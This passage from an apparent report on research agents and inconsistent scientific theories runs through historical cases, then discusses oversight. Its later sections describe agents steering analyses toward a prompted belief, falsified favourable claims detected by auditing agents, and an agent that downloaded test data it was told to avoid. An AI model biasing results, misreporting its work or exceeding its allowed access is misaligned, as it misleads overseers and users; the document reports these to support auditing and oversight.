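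It does suggest a way for a strict agent to limit the damage. If scientists always cut out the faulty part and carry on with the rest, the agent could do the same. Martínez-Ordaz doubts that they always can. She follows the physicist Pierre Duhem, who observed in 1906 that a failed prediction counts against the whole group of hypotheses behind it, without showing which one is wrong.

Her example is the solar neutrino. In 1967 Ray Davis tried to count these very light particles, which the Sun produces in nuclear reactions, using a 100,000-gallon tank of dry-cleaning fluid a mile underground. A neutrino occasionally turns a chlorine atom in the fluid into radioactive argon, so Davis extracted the argon and counted its decays. John Bahcall's model of the Sun had predicted 2.5 times as many neutrinos as Davis found. The comparison relied on nuclear physics, astrophysics, radiochemistry and the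 theory of neutrinos, and the fault could have been in any of them. Martínez-Ordaz's dissertation, *Applications of Paraconsistent Tools in the Study of Tolerance towards Contradictions* (2019), recounts that each man blamed the other's half of the work, and that both groups spent 1968 checking without removing the discrepancy. Physicists kept using the solar model for more than thirty years before learning in 2001 that the mistake was in their assumptions about neutrinos, which have mass and come in different types.

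This was an anomaly, so a strict agent could also have kept working. But the source of an internal contradiction can be just as hard to locate, and removing the wrong assumption can do serious damage. Without his assumptions about the hole and the back of the screen, Kirchhoff would have had no derivation.

### Keeping a result without its derivation

A strict agent might have kept more than its critics think. In some cases it would not have found the contradiction, and given a short list of assumptions, it would have found none in Bohr's explanation of hydrogen. It could also have done what Einstein did when he treated Planck's resonator formula as a separate assumption. In the same way, it could have dropped Kirchhoff's derivation and kept his diffraction formula, which is harmless by itself and agrees with experiments. It could also have kept the calculus as a list of rules, such as that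 the derivative of xⁿ is nxⁿ⁻¹, with no account of infinitesimals.

But somebody has to find the formula first, and an agent that saw the contradiction at the outset would never write the formula down. It would lose little if it learned of the contradiction after Kirchhoff had published. Rules also cover only some cases. The rule for xⁿ does not give the derivative of sin x, so the agent would need the reasoning it had given up to handle a new kind of function.

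Strictness therefore does the most harm when the contradiction is obvious from the start, as it was with infinitesimals, and the least when other people have already collected the results. A single strict agent might do nearly as well as its tolerant colleagues because it could use their results. If every agent in a field ran on the same strict model, there would be no tolerant colleagues to produce those results.

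### Substitutes that came too late

Norton's consistent derivation of Planck's law is the best evidence that a famous contradiction was unnecessary. But it appeared in 1987 and relies on a result from relativity that Einstein published in 1905, so Planck could not have used it in 1900. Norton notes that electrodynamics at the time was typically consistent with relativity, though no one said so. That explains why the borrowed results were sound, but it would not have helped someone looking for premises.

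Brown warns against reading later, consistent theories back into earlier work. He suggests that quantum mechanics was so radical that physicists might never have developed it without the successes of the old quantum theory. If he is right, a community of strict agents waiting for a consistent theory might never have found one, because their rule would have kept them from doing the work that led to it. Brown's suggestion is a guess, though it fits the order of events.

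*Inconsistency and scientific realism* (Saatsi, 2014) develops Norton's approach into a framework for explaining why internally inconsistent models succeed. Such explanations are usually easiest to give once there is a better theory to compare with, as with Maxwell's equations and Kirchhoff's slit.

According to Frisch's *Inconsistency in Classical Electrodynamics* (2004), physicists never found a consistent substitute for the theory. They treat an electron circling in a magnetic field in two steps. They first use the Lorentz force to find the orbit, a circle at constant speed. They then put that orbit into Maxwell's equations to find how much energy the electron radiates, although losing that energy should have changed the orbit.

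Norton would permit such a theory only if a single consistent part of it gave all the accepted predictions, and only as a stage on the way to a consistent theory. Frisch answers that physicists accept the results of both steps, as well as conservation of energy, and that a century of attempts has produced no satisfactory replacement. Michael Kiessling's proof about charges spread over a small volume suggests that this last claim is too strong. The weaker claim that no replacement is as easy to use seems right, because physicists still calculate with the simpler equation.

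### Failures that left no record

The calculus and Bohr's atom are famous because they worked. Suppose twenty inconsistent theories have been productive. The success rate is one in two if scientists tried forty such theories, but one in two hundred if they tried four thousand. Historians would know of the same twenty successes either way, since the failures probably ended in notebooks or rejected manuscripts.

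The difference matters to anyone choosing a policy. If developing a theory costs C and a success is worth V, the work is worthwhile on average only when the success rate p satisfies

pV > C

If V is a hundred times C, tolerating inconsistent proposals is well worthwhile when one in two succeeds, but not when only one in two hundred does. Nobody knows p, the actual success rate for these proposals, or the rate for consistent ones, most of which also fail. An agent with limited time has to compare the two rates.

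People find this kind of bias hard to correct for. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed participants successful companies whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated, then asked them to bet on a new company. Participants acknowledged that the examples were biased but were still misled by them.

However, ideas that would have succeeded if people hadn't dropped them over a contradiction have left no record either, so the missing records do not favour the strict rule. The known examples may be unrepresentative in other ways. Vickers thinks many of the famous cases were hardly inconsistent, while Brown believes inconsistencies are much more common in scientific reasoning than the short list of examples suggests.

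The historical cases can refute the claim that a contradictory theory is always useless, since that takes only one good counterexample, but they can't show that tolerance helps on average. Research agents could eventually provide better evidence because their logs also record the failures.

### Cheap search for repairs

A strict agent gives up whatever it could have done with an inconsistent theory while it looks for a consistent replacement. Mathematicians took 277 years to find a consistent theory of infinitesimals. An agent that could find one in an afternoon would give up almost nothing by being strict.

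Some historical repairs look easy for a program, such as deleting half of one of Kirchhoff's assumptions or dropping the ban behind Pauli's contradiction. AI-Hilbert has already made this kind of choice. Einstein's repair was harder because nobody had listed the faulty assumption, and early calculus needed a new concept, the limit. But AI systems now introduce new abstractions in mathematics, so we can't rule out that they could make these harder repairs too.

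A quick search can also return too many answers, as Seeliger found with his laws of gravity. Choosing well among them takes evidence, which is still slow and expensive to get in the laboratory sciences.

Cheap computing also makes inconsistency easier to tolerate, since one copy of an agent can develop the contradictory theory while another looks for a repair. Šešelja (2017), in *Scientific Pluralism and Inconsistency Toleration*, defends this kind of hedging for human scientists, arguing that a community does well to pursue two incompatible theories because nobody knows in advance which will lead to an acceptable one. Her defence also covers theories that contradict themselves, as long as scientists treat them as worth pursuing and do not yet accept them as settled knowledge.

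One reason to make agents stricter than people is that an agent working with a new contradictory theory could easily bring a forbidden assumption into a calculation without noticing. Physics students learn from worked problems which equations to use in a given situation and, as Frisch suggests, which inferences not to draw. A language model may have picked up the same habits for old theories from the same textbooks, but a new theory has no textbook. In Zhang's Decay World, the models stated an unfamiliar rule correctly and then calculated with a familiar one.

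### A theory with probability zero

There is also a Bayesian argument for the strict rule. An agent might rank its theories by how probable they are given the evidence. If T is a theory and E is the evidence, Bayes's rule is

P(T given E) = P(E given T) × P(T) / P(E)

A contradiction has probability zero, and so does any theory T that implies one. No evidence E can raise the theory's probability above zero. (Strictly speaking, P(E given T) is undefined.) An agent that ranked theories by probability would put Kirchhoff's inconsistent theory below the hypothesis that the Moon is hollow, which is very unlikely but possible.

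However, similar reasoning would give Newton's mechanics a probability close to zero, since it is almost certainly false as a complete account of motion. Engineers instead need the probability that its predictions are accurate enough for building bridges.

An agent can also assign a probability to such a claim about a contradictory theory. Let R be the statement "Kirchhoff's formula is accurate to within 1% when the hole is at least ten wavelengths wide". R is about a formula and some measurements, and it could be true or false. Under a rule from Pierre-Simon Laplace, someone who starts with no opinion about a success rate and then sees n successes in n trials should give the next trial a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). After fifty successful tests, this probability is 51/52, or about 98%. The rule assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones, so it does not apply to a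 hole narrower than one wavelength.

R has to refer to a particular formula rather than to "the predictions of Kirchhoff's theory", because by explosion a contradictory theory predicts everything. The Bayesian reply therefore works only for an agent that has already restricted the inferences it draws.

Frisch's account of what it means to accept a theory fits this reply. He thinks scientists who accept a theory are committed to its reliability within some domain, not to its literal truth. An inconsistent theory can then be acceptable, as long as predictions from its incompatible parts agree as closely as the task requires and nobody puts the theory forward as a universal physics.

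The circling electron shows how the first condition works. In a magnetic field of 1 tesla, a slow electron makes about 28 billion circuits a second. The Lorentz force implies that its kinetic energy stays constant, while Maxwell's equations imply that it radiates away about one part in 70 billion of that energy on each circuit. The two predictions are practically the same over a thousand circuits, but after a second they differ by about a third of the electron's initial kinetic energy.

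Frisch's own figures concern very brief forces, for which the conflict becomes serious only at around 10⁻²⁴ seconds, where classical physics has already failed. Small errors can also build up over a long calculation, so the domain needs a limit on duration too. Physicists can work out both limits from the theory itself, before any experiment goes wrong, whereas they could not have learned from Newton's mechanics alone that it fails at high speeds.

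### Partial truth

Newton da Costa and Steven French offer another way to keep a contradictory theory, by treating its statements as partially true. Vickers (2009) explains how this works in *Can Partial Structures Accommodate Inconsistent Science?* An ordinary model specifies whether each object has each property. A partial structure may leave some of these questions open. A statement is partially true if some way of settling the open questions makes it true.

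An electron in a radio antenna and an electron in a stationary state of Bohr's atom both accelerate. The one in the antenna radiates, but suppose it is left open whether the other does. "Every accelerating charge radiates" is then partially true, because it would be true if the second electron also radiated. "The electron in the stationary state does not radiate" is also partially true, because the opposite answer would make it true. No answer makes both sentences true, so a reasoner may hold each of them without asserting the two together. French similarly treats Bohr's stationary states as something physicists had not yet established either way.

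The definition of partial truth is easy to satisfy: if a structure leaves everything open, even "all electrons are pink" counts as partially true. Vickers does not regard this as an objection, since some structures are more informative than others, but he doubts that the method has revealed much about actual science. Most of the disputes about Bohr and electrodynamics are over which assumptions belong to the theory, and someone has to decide that before representing them. For an agent, the useful part of the method is a third label, "open", beside "true" and "false", though the agent can't tell from the label which calculations to trust.

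### Ignorance as a reason to tolerate

Martínez-Ordaz (2020), in *The ignorance behind inconsistency toleration*, argues that tolerating an inconsistency can be rational because of what scientists do not know. She distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. Scientists may currently be unable to tell which of the conflicting statements is false. Or they may not know the theory's relevant patterns of inference, so they cannot tell how changing one part would affect the rest.

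Her dissertation applies the first idea to geology. In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. This explained why the coasts of South America and Africa match, and why Brazil and India have ancient glacial deposits. Other geologists held that continents and oceans had always been where they are, and their theory accounted for shallow earthquakes. Harold Jeffreys objected that the ocean floor was too rigid for continents to move through, and at the time nobody could test whether this ruled out drift. Geologists relied on one theory for some phenomena and its rival for others.

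This was a conflict between theories, which the strict rule allows, but the same reasoning applies to contradictions within a theory. It has the advantage of limiting how long a contradiction is tolerated, because the excuse no longer holds once someone finds out which statement is false.

Not knowing which part of a contradictory theory is wrong isn't enough by itself to justify keeping it, though, since the same may be true of a worthless theory. Graham Priest says that accepting an inconsistent theory can be rational if it is markedly better than its rivals on enough other criteria, such as agreement with the evidence. Šešelja also asks for some means of tackling the problem. Continental drift had this by the late 1920s, when Arthur Holmes suggested that currents inside the Earth might carry the continents.

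### Climate models that disagree at the edges

Climate scientists use incompatible models routinely. A global climate model divides the atmosphere into cells too large to show local terrain, so it cannot tell the planners of a bridge how high a particular river may rise. A regional model covers a smaller area with a finer grid and shorter time steps. It still needs to know what weather is arriving from outside, and climatologists supply this by nesting it inside the global model. Brown describes a cycle like this:

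1. The regional model runs for several short steps and calculates the temperature, pressure and so on at each of its points.
2. The global model completes one of its longer steps, and its values near the edge of the region differ from the regional ones.
3. The program overwrites the regional values in a border strip, using averages of nearby global values, and smooths the join.
4. The regional model starts again from the altered state.

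At the end of every cycle, the procedure has assigned two temperatures to the same place at the same moment. Brown reconstructs the procedure with chunk and permeate, using one chunk for each model and a third for the output. The altered state returns to the regional chunk under a new label, so it does not contradict the values it replaces. Climatologists are not worried about the inconsistency, and Brown thinks they are right not to worry, because they know the limits of both models and no fundamental principle is at stake.

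The models contradict each other in the border strip only if each value is read as a statement of fact, in which case a strict agent would have to stop at the end of the first cycle. It seems more natural to read the values as estimates, so that the program has merely replaced a worse estimate with a better one. On that reading, climate modelling is a weak example of tolerated contradiction but a good example of how easily an agent that treats estimates as facts could halt useful work.

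Climate modelling is also a present-day test of whether a consistent substitute takes more work. Climatologists can avoid the inconsistency by building a single global model with a finer grid over the region they care about. Such models are harder to implement because the uneven grid causes technical problems and small-scale processes need different treatment in cells of different sizes.

### Three policies compared

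Norton found three reactions among people who worked on Newtonian cosmology. Some did not notice the contradiction, some knew of it but ignored the unwanted results, and others, like Seeliger, changed an assumption.

An agent's designers have a similar choice among three policies. Under rejection, the agent follows the strict rule in full. Under free tolerance, it may combine any of its assumptions anywhere. Under restricted tolerance, it keeps calculating but combines only specified results within a stated domain, and it treats the conflict as a problem still to be resolved. In the table, italics mark conjecture.

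| Case | Reject | Tolerate freely | Tolerate under restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early calculus | *Keeps to Greek geometry until someone finds limits* | Grandi's series gets three different sums | Correct tangents for over a century |
| Kirchhoff's diffraction | *Keeps the bare formula at most* | *Trusts the formula right up to the screen* | Accurate predictions for wide holes |
| Planck's law | *Has no derivation of the law for years* | The premises also yield the false Rayleigh–Jeans law | Planck's law |
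| Bohr's hydrogen atom | *Loses nothing if its list of assumptions is short* | *Concludes that atoms collapse and that they do not* | Spectra of hydrogen and ionised helium |
| Pauli's crossed fields | *Gives up the old quantum theory before a successor exists* | *Permits and bans the same orbit* | Physicists kept calculating until quantum mechanics arrived |
| Newtonian cosmology | Seeliger restored consistency with a wrong law | The premises yield any force at all | One chosen force, in agreement with general relativity |
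| Light in 1905 | *Might restore consistency by keeping the ether* | *Predicts two speeds for one flash* | *Gains little, since Einstein soon found the fault* |

Free tolerance does badly in every case, and physicists did not practise it. Rejecting inconsistent theories would probably have held science back a great deal in the cases of the calculus and Planck's law, and little or not at all in those of hydrogen and light. Pauli's contradiction is an intermediate case, because the old quantum theory was already failing for other reasons.

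Restricted tolerance looks best partly because the last column lists restrictions that worked, and people often learned which ones worked by trying them. A plausible restriction can also be too strict. In 1980, Nicholas Rescher and Robert Brandom proposed a system in which a reasoner may hold statements from two conflicting collections but may not join them into one. Norton objects that physicists obtained Planck's law by joining two such statements, a classical formula for the resonators and a quantum formula for their average energy. An agent that kept the two collections apart would have missed the law, even though it would have avoided every contradiction.

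## Designing and overseeing research agents that meet contradictions

Rescher and Brandom's system shows that a restriction can be too strict, but an agent that can change its restrictions at will is hardly restricted. When hydrogen's electron drops from the second orbit to the lowest, Bohr's rule gives one frequency for the emitted light. Classical electrodynamics gives two others, depending on whether one uses the electron's rate of revolution before or after the jump. An agent that chose its rule after seeing the spectrum could explain a line at any of these three frequencies, and each explanation would look like ordinary physics.

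The main danger of tolerating a contradiction is that an agent free to reason from either side can support whatever conclusion it is biased toward. Its designers should therefore set the restrictions on its reasoning before anyone knows the result, and let others inspect them.

### Opposite conclusions from the same data

Experiments on data analysis, where agents have a similar freedom to choose their methods, suggest how serious the danger is. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same survey data and asked whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state. They prompted half the agents with a belief in favour of immigration and half with one against it, and instructed all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report.

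The agents with the favourable belief tended to find that immigration increases support for welfare, and the others tended to find the opposite. The gap between their average estimates was 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposing views. In the first round the two groups got nearly identical results. Their results diverged as they tried different statistical models, and the final choice of what to report widened the gap. At one point, two agents saw almost the same negative estimate. One took it as evidence that immigration reduces support, while the other suspected that differences between countries had distorted it and changed the statistical model.

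Reviewers had little to object to because either response is defensible. Across this question and three others, an AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160 reports, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they examined. However, when Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare, the two groups still disagreed, but by a smaller margin.

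Specifying the question more precisely does not solve the problem. Miao and colleagues saw similar gaps when every agent had to estimate the same quantity. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) also fixed the quantity in advance, and ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between agents told the hypothesis was implausible and agents encouraged to hunt for support. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs, but the approved ones still varied widely. Merely telling agents that the hypothesis was plausible had a modest effect, perhaps because these agents did not have to work through 100 models before choosing one.

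For a contradictory theory, then, the restrictions have to specify both the quantity the agent will calculate and the assumptions it may use. Bisht and colleagues propose that AI scientists register their hypotheses in a public database before running any simulation or laboratory test. Clinical trials already require preregistration. Researchers in other fields have mostly avoided the extra work, but an agent could register its hypotheses with one automatic request, and its restrictions at the same time.

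### A record of known contradictions

An agent could keep those restrictions in a record with one entry for each contradiction it knows about. The format below is a proposal, which nobody has tested. It borrows the separate groups of chunk and permeate and adds conditions for ending the arrangement. An agent working on Bohr's atom at the end of 1913 might have written:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
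| Conflicting statements | (a) Every accelerating charge radiates. (b) An electron in a stationary state accelerates. (c) An electron in a stationary state does not radiate. |
| Evidence | For (a), experiments with radio waves and other effects much larger than an atom. For (b) and (c) together, the stability of atoms and the hydrogen spectrum. |
| Belief and use | Believe (a) for large-scale effects. Use (b) and (c) in calculations without believing in the orbits. |
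| Where each applies | Use (b) and (c) inside atoms that have one electron. Use (a) outside atoms, including in measuring instruments. |
| What may cross | Calculated frequencies may pass to classical optics, to predict where lines fall behind a grating. Classical rates of revolution may pass to the quantum calculation only above the 100th orbit. |
| What may not cross | Everything else, including (a) and any "if … then" statement derived from it. |
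| Next test | Look for the predicted hydrogen series in the extreme ultraviolet. |
| What would end the arrangement | A contradiction among the quantum assumptions alone; a one-electron spectrum that they still cannot explain after a year's work; or a consistent theory that predicts the same lines. |

Fowler's objection about the helium lines would not have ended this arrangement, because Bohr answered it by correcting the mass in his calculation. Pauli's contradiction about crossed fields would have met the first ending condition, and quantum mechanics the last. Ordinary helium, with two electrons, lies outside the stated range, so the failed calculations for it would have been a reason not to extend the theory, but not a reason to give up its account of the hydrogen spectrum.

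The limit at the 100th orbit is arbitrary, and the agent would have set it only because the classical rule fails for small orbits. The agent should record this in the entry, because a restriction chosen to fit known results gains no support from fitting them. The agent could still amend an entry, but only results that arrived after the amendment should count as tests of the amended version. The one-year deadline is also arbitrary, but without a deadline the agent could keep proposing corrections forever.

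Each result should also list the entries it relied on, much as a truth maintenance system lists assumptions. If an arrangement ended, the agent could then find every conclusion that needed rechecking. The record also lets a reader see whether the agent kept to the restrictions it chose. It doesn't show which restrictions will work, and it can't help with contradictions that nobody has noticed.

### Using conflicts to choose the next hypothesis

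Some existing systems keep a similar record for anomalies. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* introduced a scaffold called EpiCompass in November 2026. EpiCompass grew out of a study of failed runs by an agent using ReAct, a simple scaffold that alternates between reasoning and acting. On NewtonBench, the set of altered physical laws, the agent's most common fault was making claims that its own data did not support. On a chemistry benchmark about the speed of enzyme reactions, it more often considered too few hypotheses. On both, about a quarter of the failures came from keeping a hypothesis after recognising evidence against it.

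EpiCompass arranges the agent's hypotheses in a tree, with each revision branching off the hypothesis it revises. It then works as follows:

1. It runs every hypothesis on every experiment so far and labels each result as supporting the hypothesis, conflicting with it or neutral.
2. The language model divides its belief among the hypotheses, in shares that add up to 1.
3. The agent receives a summary of the conflicts. The summary also lists experiments that no hypothesis explains, inputs that the agent has never varied, and pairs of hypotheses that no experiment has separated.
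4. When the agent wants to propose a hypothesis, the model generates four and selects one, preferring a candidate that explains what the existing ones cannot.
5. When the agent first tries to submit an answer, it sees the whole tree and may revise the answer, run more experiments or confirm it.

Gogleva and colleagues found that models often failed to work out what each hypothesis predicts, and the first step supplies those predictions. A hypothesis with conflicts also stays in the tree, so one bad result does not eliminate it.

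EpiCompass found the hidden law more often than ReAct with all three language models:

| Language model | NewtonBench, ReAct | NewtonBench, EpiCompass | Enzyme reactions, ReAct | Enzyme reactions, EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 60.9% | 64.2% | 79.0% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 37.7% | 53.0% | 87.7% | 90.1% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% | 72.1% | 69.1% | 85.2% |

On a third benchmark, which simulates worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion, EpiCompass cut the error in predicted motion at least tenfold. The agents' written explanations improved much less, and with Gemini-3.7-Flash they got slightly worse even though its predictions improved.

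With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on NewtonBench, the share of runs in which the agent kept a belief despite recognised conflicts fell from 15.7% to 9.5%. Unsupported claims fell from 25.1% to 19.8%, and overly narrow searches only from 16.9% to 14.8%. Tests that removed parts of the system one after another gave these scores with the same model:

| Version | NewtonBench | Enzyme reactions |
|---|---|---|
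| Full system | 60.9% | 79.0% |
| Without belief updates | 57.7% | 67.9% |
| Also without the final review | 54.6% | 64.2% |
| Also without choosing among candidates | 47.8% | 64.2% |

Belief updates made the most difference in chemistry, while choosing among candidates mattered most in physics. Removing the parts in a different order might have given different figures, so the table does not show what each part would contribute alone.

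The gains don't necessarily conflict with the finding by Ríos-García and colleagues that the scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variance in success, against 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. They compared only two simple scaffolds, including ReAct, which EpiCompass improved on. The scaffold's share of the variance depends on which scaffolds are compared, so a very different one might still improve success much more.

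On NewtonBench, the choice of language model still matters more than adding EpiCompass. With ReAct, the best and worst of the three models are 28.8 points apart, while EpiCompass adds between 5.6 and 15.3 points. On each benchmark, EpiCompass adds least to the model that was already best. Its benefit may shrink as models improve, although a high starting score also leaves less room for improvement.

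EpiCompass handles only conflicts between a hypothesis and an experiment, and has no step that looks for contradictions among the assumptions behind a hypothesis. Each hypothesis is a program that returns one prediction for each experiment. A program that calculated Kirchhoff's diffraction formula would therefore run normally, and EpiCompass would evaluate it only by its predictions.

### Permanent records and human decisions

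The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* described in July 2026, keeps a log for every hypothesis. The agent can add entries to the log but cannot delete or overwrite them. The agent assigns each hypothesis a probability, which it may change only by attaching evidence. If the evidence comes from a calculation or an analysis, the agent must also certify that the method was sound. It may mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and as refuted only at 0.2 or less. If it cannot test a hypothesis any further, it marks it as dormant and gives a reason.

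In one run the agent studied how metal atoms arrange themselves in a family of crystals. It gave a plausible textbook mechanism a probability of 0.50, which the evidence lowered to 0.14. It then proposed a refined version with a probability of 0.58, which fell to 0.18. The log records which piece of evidence caused each change.

The main weakness is that the agent certifies its own evidence. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended up supported, which could mean that the agent judged well or that its tests of the hypotheses it favoured were too weak. The rules also apply to one hypothesis at a time, so two incompatible hypotheses could both reach 0.8, even though their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. A program could easily catch this if somebody had marked the two as incompatible.

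The protocol also requires a capable model. On one task, GPT-5.5 reached a verdict on every hypothesis or marked it dormant in all three of its runs, while GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses open.

Someone other than the agent could approve the restrictions. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that pauses between rounds of research so that a scientist can choose, edit or replace the next hypothesis. The paper compares a steered run with an autonomous one on predicting how mutations change what a protein does. The median correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.551 with steering and 0.531 without. The steered run did better on 134 of 217 sets of measurements, but the comparison involved only one scientist and one run of each kind, so the small difference may not hold for other people.

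The pause would be a natural time for the scientist to approve an entry in a record of contradictions. They would not need to supervise every calculation, and the agent could not quietly loosen a restriction halfway through a round.

### Consistent agents that disagree

Designers could instead keep every agent consistent and give rival theories to different agents. One agent would work with classical electrodynamics and another with Bohr's assumptions. Neither agent would break the strict rule, and the community would still pursue both theories.

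Research on human communities gives some support for this. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) describes the philosopher Kevin Zollman's simulations of networks of scientists who choose between actions with different average payoffs. Suppose an old treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 55%, but nobody knows the second figure. The new treatment has about a 26% chance of curing four or fewer of its first ten patients. If every doctor sees that result and goes back to the old treatment, nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake, but if only a few doctors see it, others keep trying the new treatment.

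Zollman found in 2007 that sparsely connected communities were slower to agree but more often right. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites his later argument that a community can settle on an inferior theory if it converges too quickly. Sarita Rosenstock and colleagues showed in 2017 that the advantage of sparse networks appears mainly when the problem is especially hard, so this advantage is not a general reason to limit communication between agents.

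The plan also requires agents that differ, and current models don't differ much. Bisht and colleagues asked models for new hypotheses based on materials science papers. By their measure, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6. For biology papers, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found average similarities of 71% to 82% between different models' answers to open-ended questions.

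Both studies measured similarity by turning texts into lists of numbers and comparing the lists. Such scores depend heavily on subject matter, so "this protein speeds up ageing" and "this protein slows down ageing" might count as very similar although they contradict each other. The studies are good evidence that models generate ideas about the same topics and mechanisms, but weaker evidence that those ideas would be consistent with each other.

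Uniform advice can also make human researchers more alike. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated teams making a series of yes-or-no choices about their methods, where the value of one choice depends on others. An AI adviser that recommended the same best practice to everyone helped only if the problem split into nearly independent parts and the teams used it in moderation. Otherwise the teams converged too early and did worse in the long run. Advice tailored to each team's other choices helped in a much wider range of cases.

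Designers could create disagreement by assigning each agent a theory. Miao and colleagues' agents disagreed reliably after reading one paragraph of instructions, but they also disagreed about the scrambled data, where there was nothing to find. Assigned disagreement helps ensure that some agent develops each theory, but it is poor evidence about which theory is right.

Agents with different theories also have to share the right information. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated agents that each held both the phlogiston and oxygen theories of burning and assigned each a probability. Phlogiston theory predicted that a solid would lose mass when burned, and oxygen theory predicted that it would gain mass. Half the agents measured the mass, which increased, and half measured how much gas the burning took up, for which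 both theories predicted the same average. When agents shared only what each theory predicted, those measuring mass came to favour oxygen and those measuring gas came to favour phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups favoured oxygen.

Hallgren and colleagues conclude that models of science need agents that can hold more than one theory, but a strict agent could do that too. Their comparison agents had a single set of estimates and no theories, so they did not test a community in which each agent defends one theory. They also supplied both theories in advance, and they caution that they have not shown that holding several theories improves discovery.

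Giving the theories to separate agents still requires restrictions on what the agents share. To test Bohr's prediction, his agent must pass a frequency to the agent that handles gratings, and someone has to decide what else may pass between them. The two agents then function as chunks. In the early calculus, the agent that assumes o is zero would have to accept 2x + o from an agent that assumes it is not. A strict agent that checked where the equation came from would reject it. Rival agents are therefore a good way to handle conflicts between theories, but they don't avoid the problem of contradictions within a single derivation.

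### Contradictory reports as a warning sign

People who oversee research agents often can't judge the science themselves, especially when it is new. But if an agent reports that a compound is stable in water and later reports that it is not, even an overseer who knows no chemistry can tell that at least one report is wrong or leaves out a condition.

A record of contradictions would make the warning more useful. If the conflict were already in the record, the overseer could check whether the agent had kept to the restrictions. If not, the overseer would need to investigate, and the agent should not be able to excuse the conflict by adding an entry afterwards. The permanent logs of the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol would show such a late addition.

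A finished report is often too short to contain both sides of a contradiction. An inflated figure may fit with the rest of the report and contradict only the research log. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's results, altered 25 of them to make the results look better, and asked another AI agent to find the false ones. They scored the agent with F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect result. The agent scored 0.965 with the full research log, but only 0.268 with just the report.

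The log also has to be well organised. Queen and colleagues altered a report by Kosmos, raising the stated coverage of one type of measurement from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught the change, because the obvious summary in the log only pointed to another file that held the correct number.

An auditing agent and the full log also helped human reviewers. Queen and colleagues gave eight reviewers an hour to find errors deliberately inserted into a paper. The four who had this help found an average of 3.5 of the errors, compared with 0.25 for the four who had only the paper and the code. In a real case, an auditing agent found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid. Queen and colleagues restored the project to an earlier stage and ran it again with tighter controls.

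These checks show whether an agent described its work accurately, but a bad analysis will pass if it is described accurately. Most of the opposing reports on immigration looked sound individually, and the problem showed only when Miao and colleagues compared them. An overseer can deliberately test for such problems by running the same analysis with opposite beliefs in the prompt, or by scrambling the data and checking whether the agent still finds an effect.

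Miao and colleagues also propose the m-value, the probability that another reasonable analysis would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. If 20 out of 1,000 reasonable analyses did so, m would be 0.02. When they applied it to the human teams' work on immigration, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5%. A low m-value is a good reason to ask why the agent chose that analysis, but it doesn't prove the result is wrong, since the unusual analysis may be the best one.

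Agreement between agents is much weaker evidence than disagreement. If two agents are each wrong one time in ten for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong one time in a hundred. If they share a blind spot, both will be wrong one time in ten, and they will agree every time. The similarity between current models suggests that shared blind spots are common. Developers should be careful about rewarding consistency in training, because an agent could learn to make its reports match without making them more accurate.

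### Where to be strict

An agent can explore with contradictory assumptions and still face a strict check on its final claims. The check would require a consistent list of statements that supports the claim on its own. The claim that Kirchhoff's formula is accurate for wide holes would pass, but his five assumptions would not pass as a description of what light does at a screen.

Claims about safety need the check most, because people usually have a preferred answer. If one model of a drug puts the highest safe dose at 10 mg and another puts it at 40 mg, an agent free to use either model could defend either figure. Until somebody resolved the conflict, a strict check would reject the claim that 40 mg is safe, and doctors would have to stay at or below 10 mg.

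An agent that controls laboratory equipment can do harm before anyone reads its report. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that AI scientists could "connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions". The check must therefore come before the action, and it should cover the particular step, such as heating a mixture to 200 °C, because a theory that predicts spectra well may be useless for predicting explosions.

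Medical claims need similar care even when nobody is in immediate danger. Robin's estimate for ripasudil conflicted with the human analysts' estimate. The research could continue despite the conflict, but somebody would have to resolve it before planning a treatment.

For published work, the check should apply to what the paper asserts as established. A journal that rejected every paper containing a contradictory theory could have turned away useful work on the old quantum theory. Journals could instead require the agent to state the contradiction, the restrictions it followed and the date it set them. Standards in mathematics can be stricter, since a proof checker will show whether a finished theorem still depends on an unproved step.

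Automated checks will raise false alarms, so a person should review a failed check before anyone discards the work. Until then the agent can keep developing the theory, but nobody should publish the claim as established or act on it.
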